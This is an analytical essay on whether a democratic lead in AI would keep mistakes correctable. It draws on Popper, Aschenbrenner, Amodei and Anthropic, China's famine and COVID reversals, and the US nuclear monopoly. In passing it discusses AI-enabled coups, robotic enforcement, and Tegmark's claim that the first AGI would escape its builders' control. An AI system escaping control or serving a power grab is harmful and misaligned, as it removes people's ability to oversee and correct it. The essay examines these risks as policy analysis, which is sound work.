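# Democratic error correction as an argument for a democratic lead in AI

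## The claim that a democratic winner could still fix its mistakes

Advocates of a democratic lead in artificial intelligence (AI) want the United States and its allies to build the most powerful systems before China does. Some argue for this on the grounds that a democratic winner would keep its elections, courts, free press and open inquiry, and so could still find and undo its mistakes, whereas an autocratic winner would make its rulers and values permanent.

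The argument assumes that AI will become far more powerful than it is now. Its proponents write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. Many of them expect this development to include an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They speak of winning because a country that entered such a period a few months early might come out of it years ahead.

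In this debate, error correction is a political system's ability to notice that a policy, leader or value is mistaken and to replace it without violence. A system can notice a mistake and still be unable to correct it, as when the officials who know a policy is failing have no power to end it. Checks are the bodies and practices that can stop or remove those in power. They include elections, courts, legislatures and a free press, as well as officials and soldiers who refuse orders, on whom much of the argument depends.

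Lock-in is a state in which nobody can change one set of values or rulers for a very long time, or ever. The philosopher William MacAskill calls one version of it "value lock-in", and his remedy, according to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, is for humanity to keep as many options open as it can. A decisive lead, often called a "decisive strategic advantage", is an advantage in AI large enough for its holder to overpower every rival. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden lists what made past regimes unstable: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, technological or social changes that favoured new values, and rebellion from within. A decisive lead removes foreign intervention as a source of instability for whoever holds it, including a democracy.

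### Removing rulers without bloodshed

The underlying idea comes from Karl Popper, the philosopher of science who published *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in 1945. In *The open society and its enemies revisited* (1988), Popper complained that political thinkers from Plato to Marx had all asked who should rule. He wanted to ask a more practical question, which was how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. In *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), an essay for the German magazine Der Spiegel, he recognised only two forms of state, those in which people can do this and those in which they cannot. By this test, Denmark is a democracy even though it is a monarchy, while the German Democratic Republic was not one despite its name.

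Popper thought majorities could be wrong about the most important matters, and he credited the Athenians with knowing this, since they banished popular leaders as a precaution against tyranny. He trusted instead in the effect of dismissal. A government that voters can throw out has a reason to keep them content, and a party that loses badly has to work out why or collapse. He opposed proportional representation because coalitions make it harder to tell whom to blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces much of his defence of democracy to his views on scientific method. In both fields he assumed that human knowledge is fallible and looked for ways to expose mistakes.

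This argument appeals to people worried about AI because it doesn't assume that American values are better than Chinese ones. Someone who thinks the US government is wrong about nearly everything can still accept it, as long as Americans can vote that government out.

Project Syndicate's *Democracy Without Democrats* points out that Popper's test helps little when the question is whether the people involved in a change of power believe in democracy. Popper answered that no majority, however large, ought to have the right to abandon the rule of law, but a majority could still do so. A vote alone also doesn't remove a defeated president, who leaves office because police, soldiers and civil servants stop taking the loser's orders. In 1988 it was reasonable to assume that any government would need those people.

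### The argument in four steps

Few writers set the whole argument out in order. Put together from its main sources, it runs like this:

1. Some state, or coalition of states, may gain a decisive lead in AI.
2. The political institutions of the state in the lead will shape what follows, at home and abroad.
3. If that state is a democracy, its institutions will survive the victory.
4. Its later mistakes will therefore stay fixable, while an autocracy's would not.

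Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, comes closest to defending the whole argument, in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, supports the same policy and accepts much of the reasoning, but he does not share Aschenbrenner's confidence about what happens to a democracy that wins.

### How a lead could become decisive

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* (June 2024), Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to argue that a technological lead can be decisive. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in. A US-led coalition of about the same size, with a technological lead he puts at 20 to 30 years, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. He then supposes that superintelligent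 systems could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. If so, a lead of one to three years in AI would give as large a military advantage as the coalition had, and in a fast intelligence explosion a lead of a few months might be enough. He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, because swarms of tiny drones and better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers before anyone fired.

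The Gulf War example shows better technology beating equal numbers on a battlefield, but it doesn't fully support his claim. The coalition stopped once it had freed Kuwait, so Saddam Hussein governed Iraq for another twelve years. A decisive lead in the full sense requires the separate capacities to overpower a rival and to decide what happens to the rival's country.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), gives a different reason to expect a lasting lead. Each generation of AI can help design the next, so whoever is ahead may pull further ahead. He calls this a runaway advantage and presents it as a risk, but doesn't say when it might happen. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) is more cautious, describing a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line. The company thinks policy could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Its evidence is mostly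 about computing power. It cites an analysis in which the Chinese firm Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027, and an estimate that stricter export controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. It describes the American lead in the models themselves as "at least several months".

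If no country ever wins the AI race outright, the claim about correction is somewhat weaker, because a country that is merely ahead still has rivals who can resist it and outlast its errors. The argument is strongest when the lead is overwhelming, which is also when nobody outside the winning country could correct it.

### What the winner would do with its lead

The best-known plan for using a lead is the entente strategy, which Amodei described in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) and took from a forthcoming paper by the think tank RAND. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and denying adversaries chips and chip-making equipment. It would then use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits to a growing group of countries that support it (the "carrot").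 Eventually, even the worst adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than continuing to compete. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

According to *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary on the essay, the new element was that democracies, having won rivals over with the benefits, would then use the same technology to get past those rivals' censors. Amodei imagines every dissident having an AI adviser as skilled as the Serbian activist Srđa Popović, who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević. In Aschenbrenner's version of the deal, by contrast, once China knows it has lost, America promises not to interfere in its affairs and shares the peaceful uses of superintelligence, in exchange for rules on safety and against proliferation. So the two leading advocates of a democratic lead disagree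 on whether the losers would remain autocracies, and neither gives people in the losing countries a vote on the terms.

Both plans assume that the winner's political system matters. Anthropic states in its 2028 paper that the political systems in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules and norms for its use, and so help determine whose security and interests it serves. This is the least controversial part of the argument, but it applies to any political system, and a winner with badly designed institutions would pass those on too.

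### Who says the mistakes would stay fixable

Aschenbrenner makes this argument explicitly. He writes that he believes in democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and that people should put their faith in "mechanisms of error correction, experimentation, competition, and adaption". The lines come almost unchanged from his earlier essay *Burkean Longtermism*, which asks the reader to imagine someone in the Middle Ages who cared about the distant future. That person might have concluded that the best way to help posterity was to spread fundamentalist Christianity by force. Aschenbrenner argues that later generations will see present-day plans the same way, so people should protect the ability of views to evolve. He quotes the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., who wrote that "time has upset many fighting faiths".

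Aschenbrenner describes the autocratic side of the comparison in more detail. A dictator with superintelligence could have robotic police, near-perfect lie detection and an army programmed to obey. He notes that all past dictatorships ended, but that this one would face no coups or uprisings.

Aschenbrenner's humility about values also weakens his own case, however. If nobody knows the right values, we should worry about anyone with the power to impose theirs, elected or not. *The Long (Self-)Correction* starts from similar doubts and comes closer to this conclusion. Its hope for eventual moral progress depends on preserving the conditions in which people have made progress so far, and on giving no one the power to derail it permanently. Aschenbrenner partly concedes the point when he writes that anyone who holds superintelligence will find it difficult to resist "the terrible temptation"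 to crush dissent, and that he dearly hopes Americans will instead rely on the wisdom of the Constitution's framers.

Amodei's 2024 essay contains no comparable argument. He sees "no strong reason" to think that AI will inherently favour democracy, and he expects it to help autocrats by improving propaganda and surveillance. He hopes that democracies could turn a temporary lead into a durable one and bring about an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the world that seemed possible when the Soviet Union collapsed. He suggests that AI could make courts less biased and help to detect violations of rights, which would make democracies better at correcting injustice. But he does not discuss what would happen if the winning coalition made a serious mistake, or who could make it change course.

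Anthropic's 2028 paper also doesn't discuss how a democratic winner would correct its mistakes. It argues that democratically elected governments should be responsible for the technology, and in its favourable scenario democratic values shape the leading models, but it says little about abuse by those governments. It names "resilience", a country's ability to stay stable and make good policy through the economic upheaval, as one of four fronts in the contest, then sets the subject aside. Anthropic also has a financial interest in the argument, since the export controls it asks for would hold back its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but doesn't refute it.

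### Whether the checks would survive

The argument depends on the assumption that winning would leave democratic institutions intact. Aschenbrenner (2024) defends it in a chapter called "The Project", where he predicts that the US government will be in charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He prefers this to leaving the work with private companies, whose chief executives might be able to overthrow the government. He argues that courts, constitutions, separated powers and generals who refuse illegal orders have held the American government in check for hundreds of years, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He adds that the US military could already seize power but hasn't. He does want some additional safeguards, such as Senate confirmation of the key officials, because Congress and even the vice president knew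 nothing of the Manhattan Project.

Democracies' record of correcting their mistakes is evidence for the claim, but it comes from a world in which governments needed people's cooperation. Aschenbrenner lists the general who refuses an illegal order among his safeguards, yet a few pages earlier he explains that a robotic army would free a dictator from that danger. He also observes that a chief executive planning a coup would not need the staff's cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them, but he does not apply this point to a president. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of the many people whose cooperation it would once have needed. An elected government in charge of The Project would be well placed to carry one out.

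Others who favour an American effort see the difficulty. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how a national project might work, traditional checks and balances were not designed for power this concentrated, and a project would need new mechanisms, something like the nuclear chain of command, to keep any one person or group from wielding it unchecked. *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026) gives the other side some support by arguing that the standard arguments for markets and democracy largely survive the arrival of transformative AI. But showing that democracy would still be worth having does not establish that the people in power would still have to accept it.

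Amodei gives the clearest account of why a democratic winner might not be able to fix its mistakes. Repression requires people to read messages, follow suspects, make arrests and, in the last resort, fire on crowds, and people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. Autocrats have therefore had to stay within what their own police and soldiers would tolerate. Powerful AI could do the work without those limits. Armed drones could replace soldiers. Software that reads all of a country's communications could replace informers and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. Propaganda tailored to each person over months or years could wear down the will to resist, and an AI strategist, a "virtual Bismarck", could coordinate the rest. Anthropic repeats the point about human enforcers in its 2028 paper, but applies it only to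 authoritarian rule.

The same mechanism applies to democracies. An elected leader who wants to ignore a court ruling or a lost election also needs other people's cooperation, and AI would reduce that need in Washington as well as in Beijing. Amodei accepts this. In his 2026 essay, he ranks the actors he worries about by their access to AI, their political power and their history of repression. The Chinese Communist Party comes first and democracies competitive in AI come second, ahead of both AI companies, including his own, and non-democratic countries with large data centres. Democracies normally have safeguards against turning the army and the intelligence services on their own citizens. He cites the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches in the United States, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of American troops for policing. But he argues that AI tools need so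 few operators that they might get around such safeguards, and adds that some are already eroding in some democracies. He likens armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it. He would still arm them, within limits on what governments may do with AI.

The 2026 essay supports one half of the comparison. Amodei argues that citizens would find an AI-equipped autocracy extremely hard to reform or overthrow, but he does not argue that a democracy with the same equipment would keep correcting itself. He thinks its citizens would have to secure that. In his account, the two winners differ in where they start, since China's government already runs a surveillance state without elections to constrain it, while a democracy would first have to break its safeguards. This claim is more modest than Aschenbrenner's and better supported.

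Speed is a separate problem. Popper's remedy has to wait for elections, but Aschenbrenner expects the critical period to be a single year in which the situation changes every week and officials make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous data. Whether a correction helps then depends on correction time, the time from the start of a mistaken policy to a binding change that ends it. A country could keep all its institutions and still correct a mistake too late.

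### The objection that nobody would control what they won

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, opposes the race itself. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a reply to Amodei's first essay, he distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively once either crosses the finish line. He thinks the entente strategy starts a suicide race. If the West tries to win, he argues, China will almost certainly try too, and both will cut corners on safety. He believes researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the first system would escape its builder's control. He predicts an "eternal 1984", with a machine as Big Brother, instead of an eternal 1991. *Keep The Future Human* also predicts a loss of control on the present course.

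Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that do specific jobs. Each country would set its own safety standards out of self-interest, as all countries do for medicines and aircraft, and would hold AGI back until its developers could give a quantitative guarantee of its safety. For comparison, he cites the accepted failure rate for jet engines, which is below 0.0001% per hour. The United States and China could later harmonise their standards and press other countries to adopt them.

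Tegmark's objection to racing is serious, but it concerns whether anyone can keep control of AI. If he is right, there will be no winner, democratic or autocratic, to fix its mistakes. The objection doesn't change how a democratic winner compares with an autocratic one if somebody does keep control.

Some invented numbers show how the two disputes fit together. A future in which democracies lead and keep control of AI scores 1, and a future in which everyone loses control scores 0. On the bleakest view, an autocratic victory also scores 0. If racing raises the democracies' chance of finishing first from 50% to 80%, it is worth it as long as it cuts the chance of anybody keeping control by less than three eighths. If the autocratic future scores 0.5 instead, on the view that autocracies also correct their mistakes sometimes, the largest acceptable cut falls to one sixth. The more firmly people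 believe that only a democracy could correct itself, the more risk of losing control they will accept to get there first. One of the first comments under Tegmark's post identified the same crux: whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarianism.

Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic would dispute that a lead reduces safety at all, because they argue that a comfortable lead gives the leader time to be careful. Aschenbrenner contrasts a two-year lead, part of which America could spend on safety research, with a two-month lead that leaves no margin. Tegmark argues that trying to open a large lead makes the other side race. By Anthropic's own estimate, the gap in May 2026 was still closer to two months than to two years.

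His objection does narrow the claim in one respect. A democracy could make the mistake of losing control of a superintelligent system, and no election could reverse that. Advocates can say at most that a democratic winner could fix its political mistakes.

Whether a democratic winner could still fix its mistakes depends on several questions that evidence can help answer. Do autocracies fail to correct themselves, or do they do so in other ways and with more harm? What did a democracy do when it alone held a decisive weapon? How long does correction take when a government makes its mistake in secret, and can elections and legislation keep pace with AI? Could a small group inside a democracy use AI to take it over, and would any government with a decisive lead leave its own values open to change? Who controls the most powerful American systems now? What protects people abroad who have no vote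 in the winning country? Could shared control among several democracies, or rules for AI systems, companies and governments, keep checks on power working once they can no longer rely on people refusing to obey?

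## How China's government corrected and failed to correct disasters

The Chinese Communist Party has governed China since 1949, and voters have never been able to remove it. In that time it caused the deadliest famine in history and then reversed the policies behind it, gave up collective farming, and dropped some of the world's strictest pandemic controls within a few weeks. So autocracies do sometimes fix their mistakes. The argument about AI depends on what made the party change course and how much harm it had done by then.

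### How a sufficient harvest became a famine

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. The state put peasants into communes, sent many of them to make steel, and took control of the country's food. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, describe how this left villagers with few ways to cope with a food shortage. Peasants ate in communal kitchens, and the state forbade them to store their own grain or move elsewhere. Whatever officials left in the commune's depot in November had to last until the next harvest. In the famine that followed, an estimated 16.5 million to 45 million people died, most of them in the countryside.

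Grain production per head fell by about 15% in 1959, a serious drop that should not have caused starvation. Meng and colleagues estimate that after the state had taken its share, the countryside still had about 2,329 calories per person per day. They put the requirement for heavy labour and healthy child growth at 1,871 calories, and for bare survival at 804. The food was badly distributed. Provinces that grew more grain per head had higher death rates, but only in the famine years. Because officials had falsified harvest figures, the three economists also estimated production from weather, soil, land area and rural population. They found the same pattern when they compared these estimates with the number of survivors born in each county, which they counted from the 1990 census.

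They attribute this to the way the state set its grain quotas. The state aimed to take all the grain peasants didn't need, so it took a larger share from productive regions. It also fixed each quota in advance, often from harvest figures two or more years old. They illustrate this with an imaginary country of two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. Harvests are 20% lower one year in five. The government sets its quotas so that each region and the city will get about 134 tons on average, and then doesn't adjust them.

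| Tons of grain | Normal harvest | Bad harvest | Quota | Left in a normal year | Left in a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 250 | 200 | 106 | 144 | 94 |
| Region B | 170 | 136 | 29 | 141 | 107 |
| City | 0 | 0 | receives 134 | 134 | 134 |

In the bad year the country grows 336 tons and needs 300, but Region A, which has the best farmland, goes hungry. If the government had recalculated after the harvest, it could have given every region 112 tons.

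Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43% of the famine's deaths. That is a large share for one administrative rule, but it leaves more than half to other causes, including the Great Leap's other policies and the political climate.

The system was crude partly because the government had too few statisticians, a shortage it made worse in 1958 by sending many able officials for re-education after a political purge. It also had reason to distrust its officials. Some hid grain to protect their villages or enrich themselves, while others inflated the harvest to impress their superiors. A fixed quota made both kinds of lie less useful. Ignoring officials' reports made some sense when there was no free press to check them, but it meant the government would be slow to find out when a harvest really had failed.

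### The warning at Lushan

Mao got one clear warning about the Great Leap. In July 1959 the party's leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort. According to Teiwes and Sun, in *Lushan Conference, July–August 1959*, Mao at first seemed ready to change the Leap significantly. Then Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, criticised the Leap in a private letter to him, and Mao answered before the whole meeting. Early in the text published as Mao (1959), *Speech At The Lushan Conference*, he complains about comrades who want to hear only good things and advises them to listen. Peng and his supporters soon lost their posts. In Time's *No Dissent*, a first-hand account, the narrator recalls expecting the meeting to moderate the party's policies and watching it do the opposite.

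Officials collected the autumn grain in October and November, so the government had about three months to act on Peng's warning. Instead, it took a share of the harvest more than a quarter larger than in 1958. Deaths peaked in early 1960. This episode fits the advocates' picture of autocracy very well, because the ruler heard about the mistake in time, punished the man who told him, and gave everyone else a reason to keep quiet.

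### The retreat of 1961 and 1962

The government began to respond systematically in the summer of 1960, a year after Lushan and more than two years into the Great Leap. It sent workers back to their villages, cut urban rations, and let households cook for themselves and grow sweet potatoes on their own strips of land. In 1961 it shipped large amounts of grain to the countryside, ran down 30 million tons of reserves, and began to import more grain than it exported.

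The government seems to have changed course because the damage was visible and some of it fell on the state itself. Starving peasants had eaten the seed and the unripe crops and were too weak to work properly, so the 1960 harvest fell again. The government depended on the peasants' grain and could not ignore this indefinitely.

In January 1962 more than 7,000 officials met in Beijing to discuss the disaster, and Peng Zhen, a senior party official (no relation to the defence minister), said that Mao had made mistakes too. A biography by the Taiwanese historian Yen-Lin Chung, reviewed in Torigian (2026), *Did Peng Zhen Rebel Against Mao?*, shows that Peng Zhen was following Mao's instructions. Mao had called the conference himself. A few days earlier he had complained that a draft report treated him like a saint, and told his deputies not to be afraid of mentioning his faults. Historians had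 long treated Peng Zhen's criticism as a revolt, which gave rival leaders more credit for correcting the disaster.

Later that year Mao decided that the deputies in charge of the retreat, among them Deng Xiaoping, had gone too far. The party had no way to correct him, and in 1966 he made another enormous mistake by launching the Cultural Revolution, which brought down nearly the entire party leadership, including Peng Zhen. The party's correction of grain policy did last, however. The state's share of the harvest fell from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% in 1965, and China has not had another famine.

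### Deng's reforms

The next major reversal came only after Mao died in September 1976. Within a month his successor, Hua Guofeng, had used the leadership's guard unit to arrest Mao's widow and three other radicals. In December 1978 a party meeting known as the Third Plenum replaced class struggle with economic modernisation as the party's priority. Over the next five years, under Deng, nearly all of China's peasants went back to farming as households. The economist Justin Yifu Lin (1992) found in *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* that crop output grew by about 42% between 1978 and 1984, and he attributed roughly half of the increase to household farming.

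Household farming had been tried before 1978. Officials in Anhui province introduced a version of it in 1961, while people were still starving, and Mao stopped it the following year. The party therefore knew of a better policy for more than 15 years before it could adopt it.

Here too, rival elites may matter less than the usual account suggests. Torigian's research suggests that Hua supported reform and faced no revolt over ideology, although many accounts say Deng's reformers defeated him at the Third Plenum. Torigian concludes that no precedent supports the hope that the party's Central Committee will force Xi Jinping to change course. The arrests of 1976 show that Chinese leaders can move against one another, but those leaders acted after Mao's death and needed armed men who would carry out the order.

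### The end of zero-COVID

China's zero-COVID policy, which used lockdowns and mass testing to stamp out every outbreak, probably saved many lives before vaccines arrived. It became much harder to defend in 2022, when the more contagious Omicron variant spread. Shanghai, a city of 25 million, spent about two months under lockdown that spring. In May the premier, Li Keqiang, told 100,000 officials by video link to focus on saving the economy. Some observers took this as a challenge to Xi, but Torigian points out that Xi may have requested it, as Mao had in 1962, and that outsiders don't know.

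On 24 November a fire in a block of flats killed at least ten people in Urumqi, which had been under lockdown for months. Crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Many people held up blank sheets of paper, and some called for Xi to step down. On 7 December the government abandoned most of the controls.

The protests probably affected when the policy ended, but it's hard to separate their effect from that of the policy's visible problems. The government had already relaxed some rules on 11 November, local authorities were running short of money for testing, and infections were at record levels.

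The government also prepared badly for the reversal. At the end of November, only 40% of people over 80 had received a booster dose. The government at first reported about 60,000 COVID deaths in hospitals over five weeks. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao et al., 2023) used obituaries from three universities and internet search data to estimate 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January (range 0.71 to 4.43 million). Li Qiang, the party chief in Shanghai during its lockdown, became premier in March.

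This comparison doesn't especially favor democracies. The central estimate is about 1.3 deaths per thousand people in China, whereas the United States reported more than 3 per thousand over the first three years of the pandemic. The Chinese case differs because nobody could make the government explain the delay or the lack of preparation, or vote it out afterwards.

### Do democracies do better?

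The economist Amartya Sen, who saw the Bengal famine of 1943 as a child, made the best-known argument that democracies prevent such disasters. In *Development as Freedom* (1999) he wrote that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy, because voters and an opposition press put pressure on politicians to prevent starvation, and newspapers report where people are hungry. In 1959 China had neither that pressure nor that reporting. Sen often quoted a 1962 conference speech in which Mao admitted that without democracy the leaders could not know what was happening below them.

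Sen's main evidence is the comparison with India, which was poor and often short of food but has avoided major famine since independence in 1947. Critics cite food crises under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Sen's defenders can reply that these crises were not true famines or that the countries were not functioning democracies, though a thesis that relies on such replies too often becomes hard to test. Even so, no democracy has had a famine on the scale of the one during the Great Leap Forward.

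Sen himself qualified his argument in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), where he and Jean Drèze compared ordinary death rates in India (12 per thousand) and China (7 per thousand). In India's 1986 population of 781 million, that difference meant 3.9 million additional deaths a year. Every eight years, India lost about as many people to ordinary poverty and ill health as China had lost in the famine. Indian newspapers reported starvation but wrote much less about children who were permanently underfed, and governments did not lose elections over them. The democratic advantage Sen identified is much weaker for slow disasters than for sudden, visible ones, and China's autocratic government did better on the slow ones.

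Economic growth is a broader test, because countries whose governments drop bad policies sooner should end up richer. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic during economic slumps, so some of the growth that follows might be a recovery that would have happened anyway. To account for this, they compared each country with its own past, adjusted for how its GDP had changed in the preceding years, and checked the result with a second method that used waves of democratisation in neighbouring countries. After 25 years, a country that became democratic had a GDP per head about 20% higher than it would otherwise have had.

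That is a real benefit, worth about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. But it's an average, and China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades after 1978 without democratising. The study also measures income rather than error correction, and the gains seem to come from more investment, schooling and better health, which a country might get in other ways. The study therefore supports a moderate preference for democracy, but not the claim that an autocratic winner's mistakes would be permanent.

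### Would a Chinese victory be worse?

Anthropic warns in its 2028 paper that, if authoritarian governments catch up or overtake America, the best models will enable automated repression at scale. A newsletter post, ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, compares the company's confidence on this subject to religious faith. There has been a more detailed argument on LessWrong, an internet forum where many people expect AI to become extremely powerful. Tomás B. (2025), in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, asked as a citizen of neither country whether anyone had actually justified the assumption. (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, and USG the US government.)

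Those who defended a democratic lead in AI mostly relied on error correction. They argued that America has courts, a free press and independent organisations that might stop someone from using early AI to seize power, and that the world would be more likely to hear about dangerous accidents there. One commenter added that American voters would get a couple of chances to change direction before anything became permanent, while the Chinese might get none. A sceptic replied that the leading AI companies in both countries publish little.

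Other commenters thought the political system would hardly matter, because whichever group controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive lead over its fellow citizens, and American checks would fail. Some foreigners worried more about America because it regards its values as universal, whereas China might be content to leave other countries alone. Several expected the Communist Party to share the wealth from AI more equally, though others pointed out that Xi has criticised "welfarism" and is reluctant to give consumers money.

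Another commenter argued that China has its own checks because the masses would force the party back on track if its leader became an unpopular dictator. The famine is strong evidence against this. Millions of people starved, yet the party stayed in power. It blamed the weather and corrupt local officials, and let peasants punish some of those officials.

By 2026 some people had begun to argue that a party so determined to keep power would be quicker than Washington to shut down an AI system that threatened to take that power. This may be partly true, but a worried Chinese engineer would have to report the danger privately to superiors instead of going to the press, which is roughly what Peng Dehuai did at Lushan. Some people also expect a superintelligent planner to avoid blunders like the Great Leap. Such a planner could have corrected the quotas, because it could estimate each harvest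 without asking local officials, but it would not have helped with a ruler who had the right information and rejected it.

In a related exchange, one participant defended the preference for America by arguing that power would almost certainly end up concentrated in a few hands if China won, since it already is, and that this was less likely if America won. On this view, the lower risk of dictatorship was enough reason to prefer America, without having to show that America would behave well. The opposing view was that any country with a decisive lead would act according to its power and needs, regardless of its history.

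The argument from relative probability seems right, and the Chinese record supports it, but it only ranks the two outcomes. It doesn't establish how much extra risk is worth taking for the better one. A commenter in Tomás B.'s thread gave illustrative chances of catastrophe of 15% under American leadership and 22% under Chinese leadership. A reckless race could add enough risk to eliminate that seven-point difference.

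The ranking would also matter more if AI removed the things that have made autocracies change course in the past. The ruler's death has been the most dependable of these, and an AI system built to preserve a ruler's goals could make it less of a turning point. Rival elites have mattered less than people assume, but the arrests of 1976 depended on guards who obeyed Hua, and robotic guards might obey only the ruler or a chosen heir. Protests would lose force if machines took over repression, as Amodei fears, and so would strikes if machines also replaced other workers.

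AI could weaken the pressure on a government to correct even disasters as visible as famine and economic collapse. Hunger hurt the Chinese state in 1960 because the state depended on the peasants' labour. If AI and robots produced most of a country's wealth, its people could become much poorer without the government losing any income. Some disasters would still harm the ruler, such as failing power stations or a disease that spread through the leadership. But correcting mistakes that hurt only everyone else would depend on the ruler choosing to change course and sticking to that choice. Mao changed course in 1961 but changed his mind again the following year.

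## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. After Japan surrendered, the United States didn't use them to conquer anyone, and it went on holding elections. No other episode comes as close to showing what a democracy does when it alone holds a decisive weapon. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, experts and officials regularly compare the monopoly with the arrival of superintelligence. *The Most Powerful Thing America Ever Did Wasn’t Building the Bomb* (2026), a post on Joe Huffman's blog that quotes Elon Musk, makes the usual case for trusting America, which is that every earlier empire with such an advantage used it to conquer, while America rebuilt the countries it had just defeated.

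The United States was in a much weaker position from 1945 to 1949 than this case assumes. The case takes for granted that the country could have dominated the world and chose not to.

### A monopoly with few bombs

The size of the stockpile was one of the government's most closely guarded secrets. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures than the Department of Energy, probably because the department counted at midyear and Gartner at the end of the year.

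| Year | Higher count | Lower count |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | 2 |
| 1946 | 11 | 9 |
| 1947 | 32 | 13 |
| 1948 | 110 | 50 |
| 1949 | 235 | 170 |
| 1950 | 369 | 299 |

Even these numbers overstate the early arsenal. In the spring of 1947 the government had parts for perhaps seven bombs but had not fully assembled any. Military planners thought they would need about 400 to defeat the Soviet Union, and they had no teams ready to assemble the few they had. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) quotes a witness who saw Truman learn this and recalled that he "looked grim and gray". The stockpile grew quickly only after the spring of 1948, when tests in the Pacific proved new designs, one of them nearly twice as powerful as the first bomb.

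### Why America didn't start a preventive war

Some people inside the government wanted a preventive war, meaning an attack on the Soviet Union before it could attack America. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a December 1947 report by the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini. The board wanted the country to redefine aggression so that American forces could strike first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that President Truman should consider this and marked the relevant passages for him. Outside the government, the philosopher Bertrand Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war, as *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins) shows.

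The boldest public statements came in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. The navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said that America should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Orvil Anderson, the general in charge of the Air War College, recommended an attack in an interview, and the air force's chief of staff removed him from his post. Time's *Background For War* reported that ordinary Americans kept discussing the idea after Truman had silenced his officials.

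In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (May 1949), a committee of six US officers, including Harmon and Rice, estimated the effect of atomic bombing on 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days. Assuming that every bomb reached its target, they estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. But they concluded that it would not make the Soviet government surrender or seriously weaken its control of the population, and that most Soviet citizens would become more willing to fight. They also concluded that the Red Army could still advance quickly into Western Europe. Holloway notes that the planners wrote the committee's finding into their next emergency war plan.

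The American lead wasn't decisive in the sense that matters for AI, because the United States could not overpower the Soviet Union, its main rival. The Soviet army was within reach of Western Europe, and the United States had sent most of its soldiers home. It had about 12 million people in uniform in 1945 and about 1.6 million two years later.

In April 1950 *NSC 68*, a secret review of American strategy for the National Security Council, considered war as one of four possible policies and rejected it. It gave the military reason first: bombing alone would not force a surrender, and the long war that followed would destroy the free institutions of Western Europe. It added that a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans" and that America would struggle to build a decent international order afterwards. It judged these moral and political objections strong enough to rule out an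 attack. It also said that America was not prepared to use its atomic superiority as a threat to extract agreements.

Public opinion was a less reliable democratic check on using the bomb than NSC 68 implies. In September 1948 Allen warned in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs* that voters might force a reluctant president to use the bomb, because they would not accept American deaths that it could prevent. The council's paper of that month, *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, advised against any public debate on whether to use the bomb, partly because the Soviets might take it as a sign of doubt.

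Truman's personal feelings seem to have mattered more. The historian Wellerstein (2025) reports that Truman told his atomic officials, "I certainly don't want to have to use them again, ever." But during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, he assured military leaders that he would order their use if he had to. Another elected president might have felt differently, so it is hard to attribute Truman's horror to democracy.

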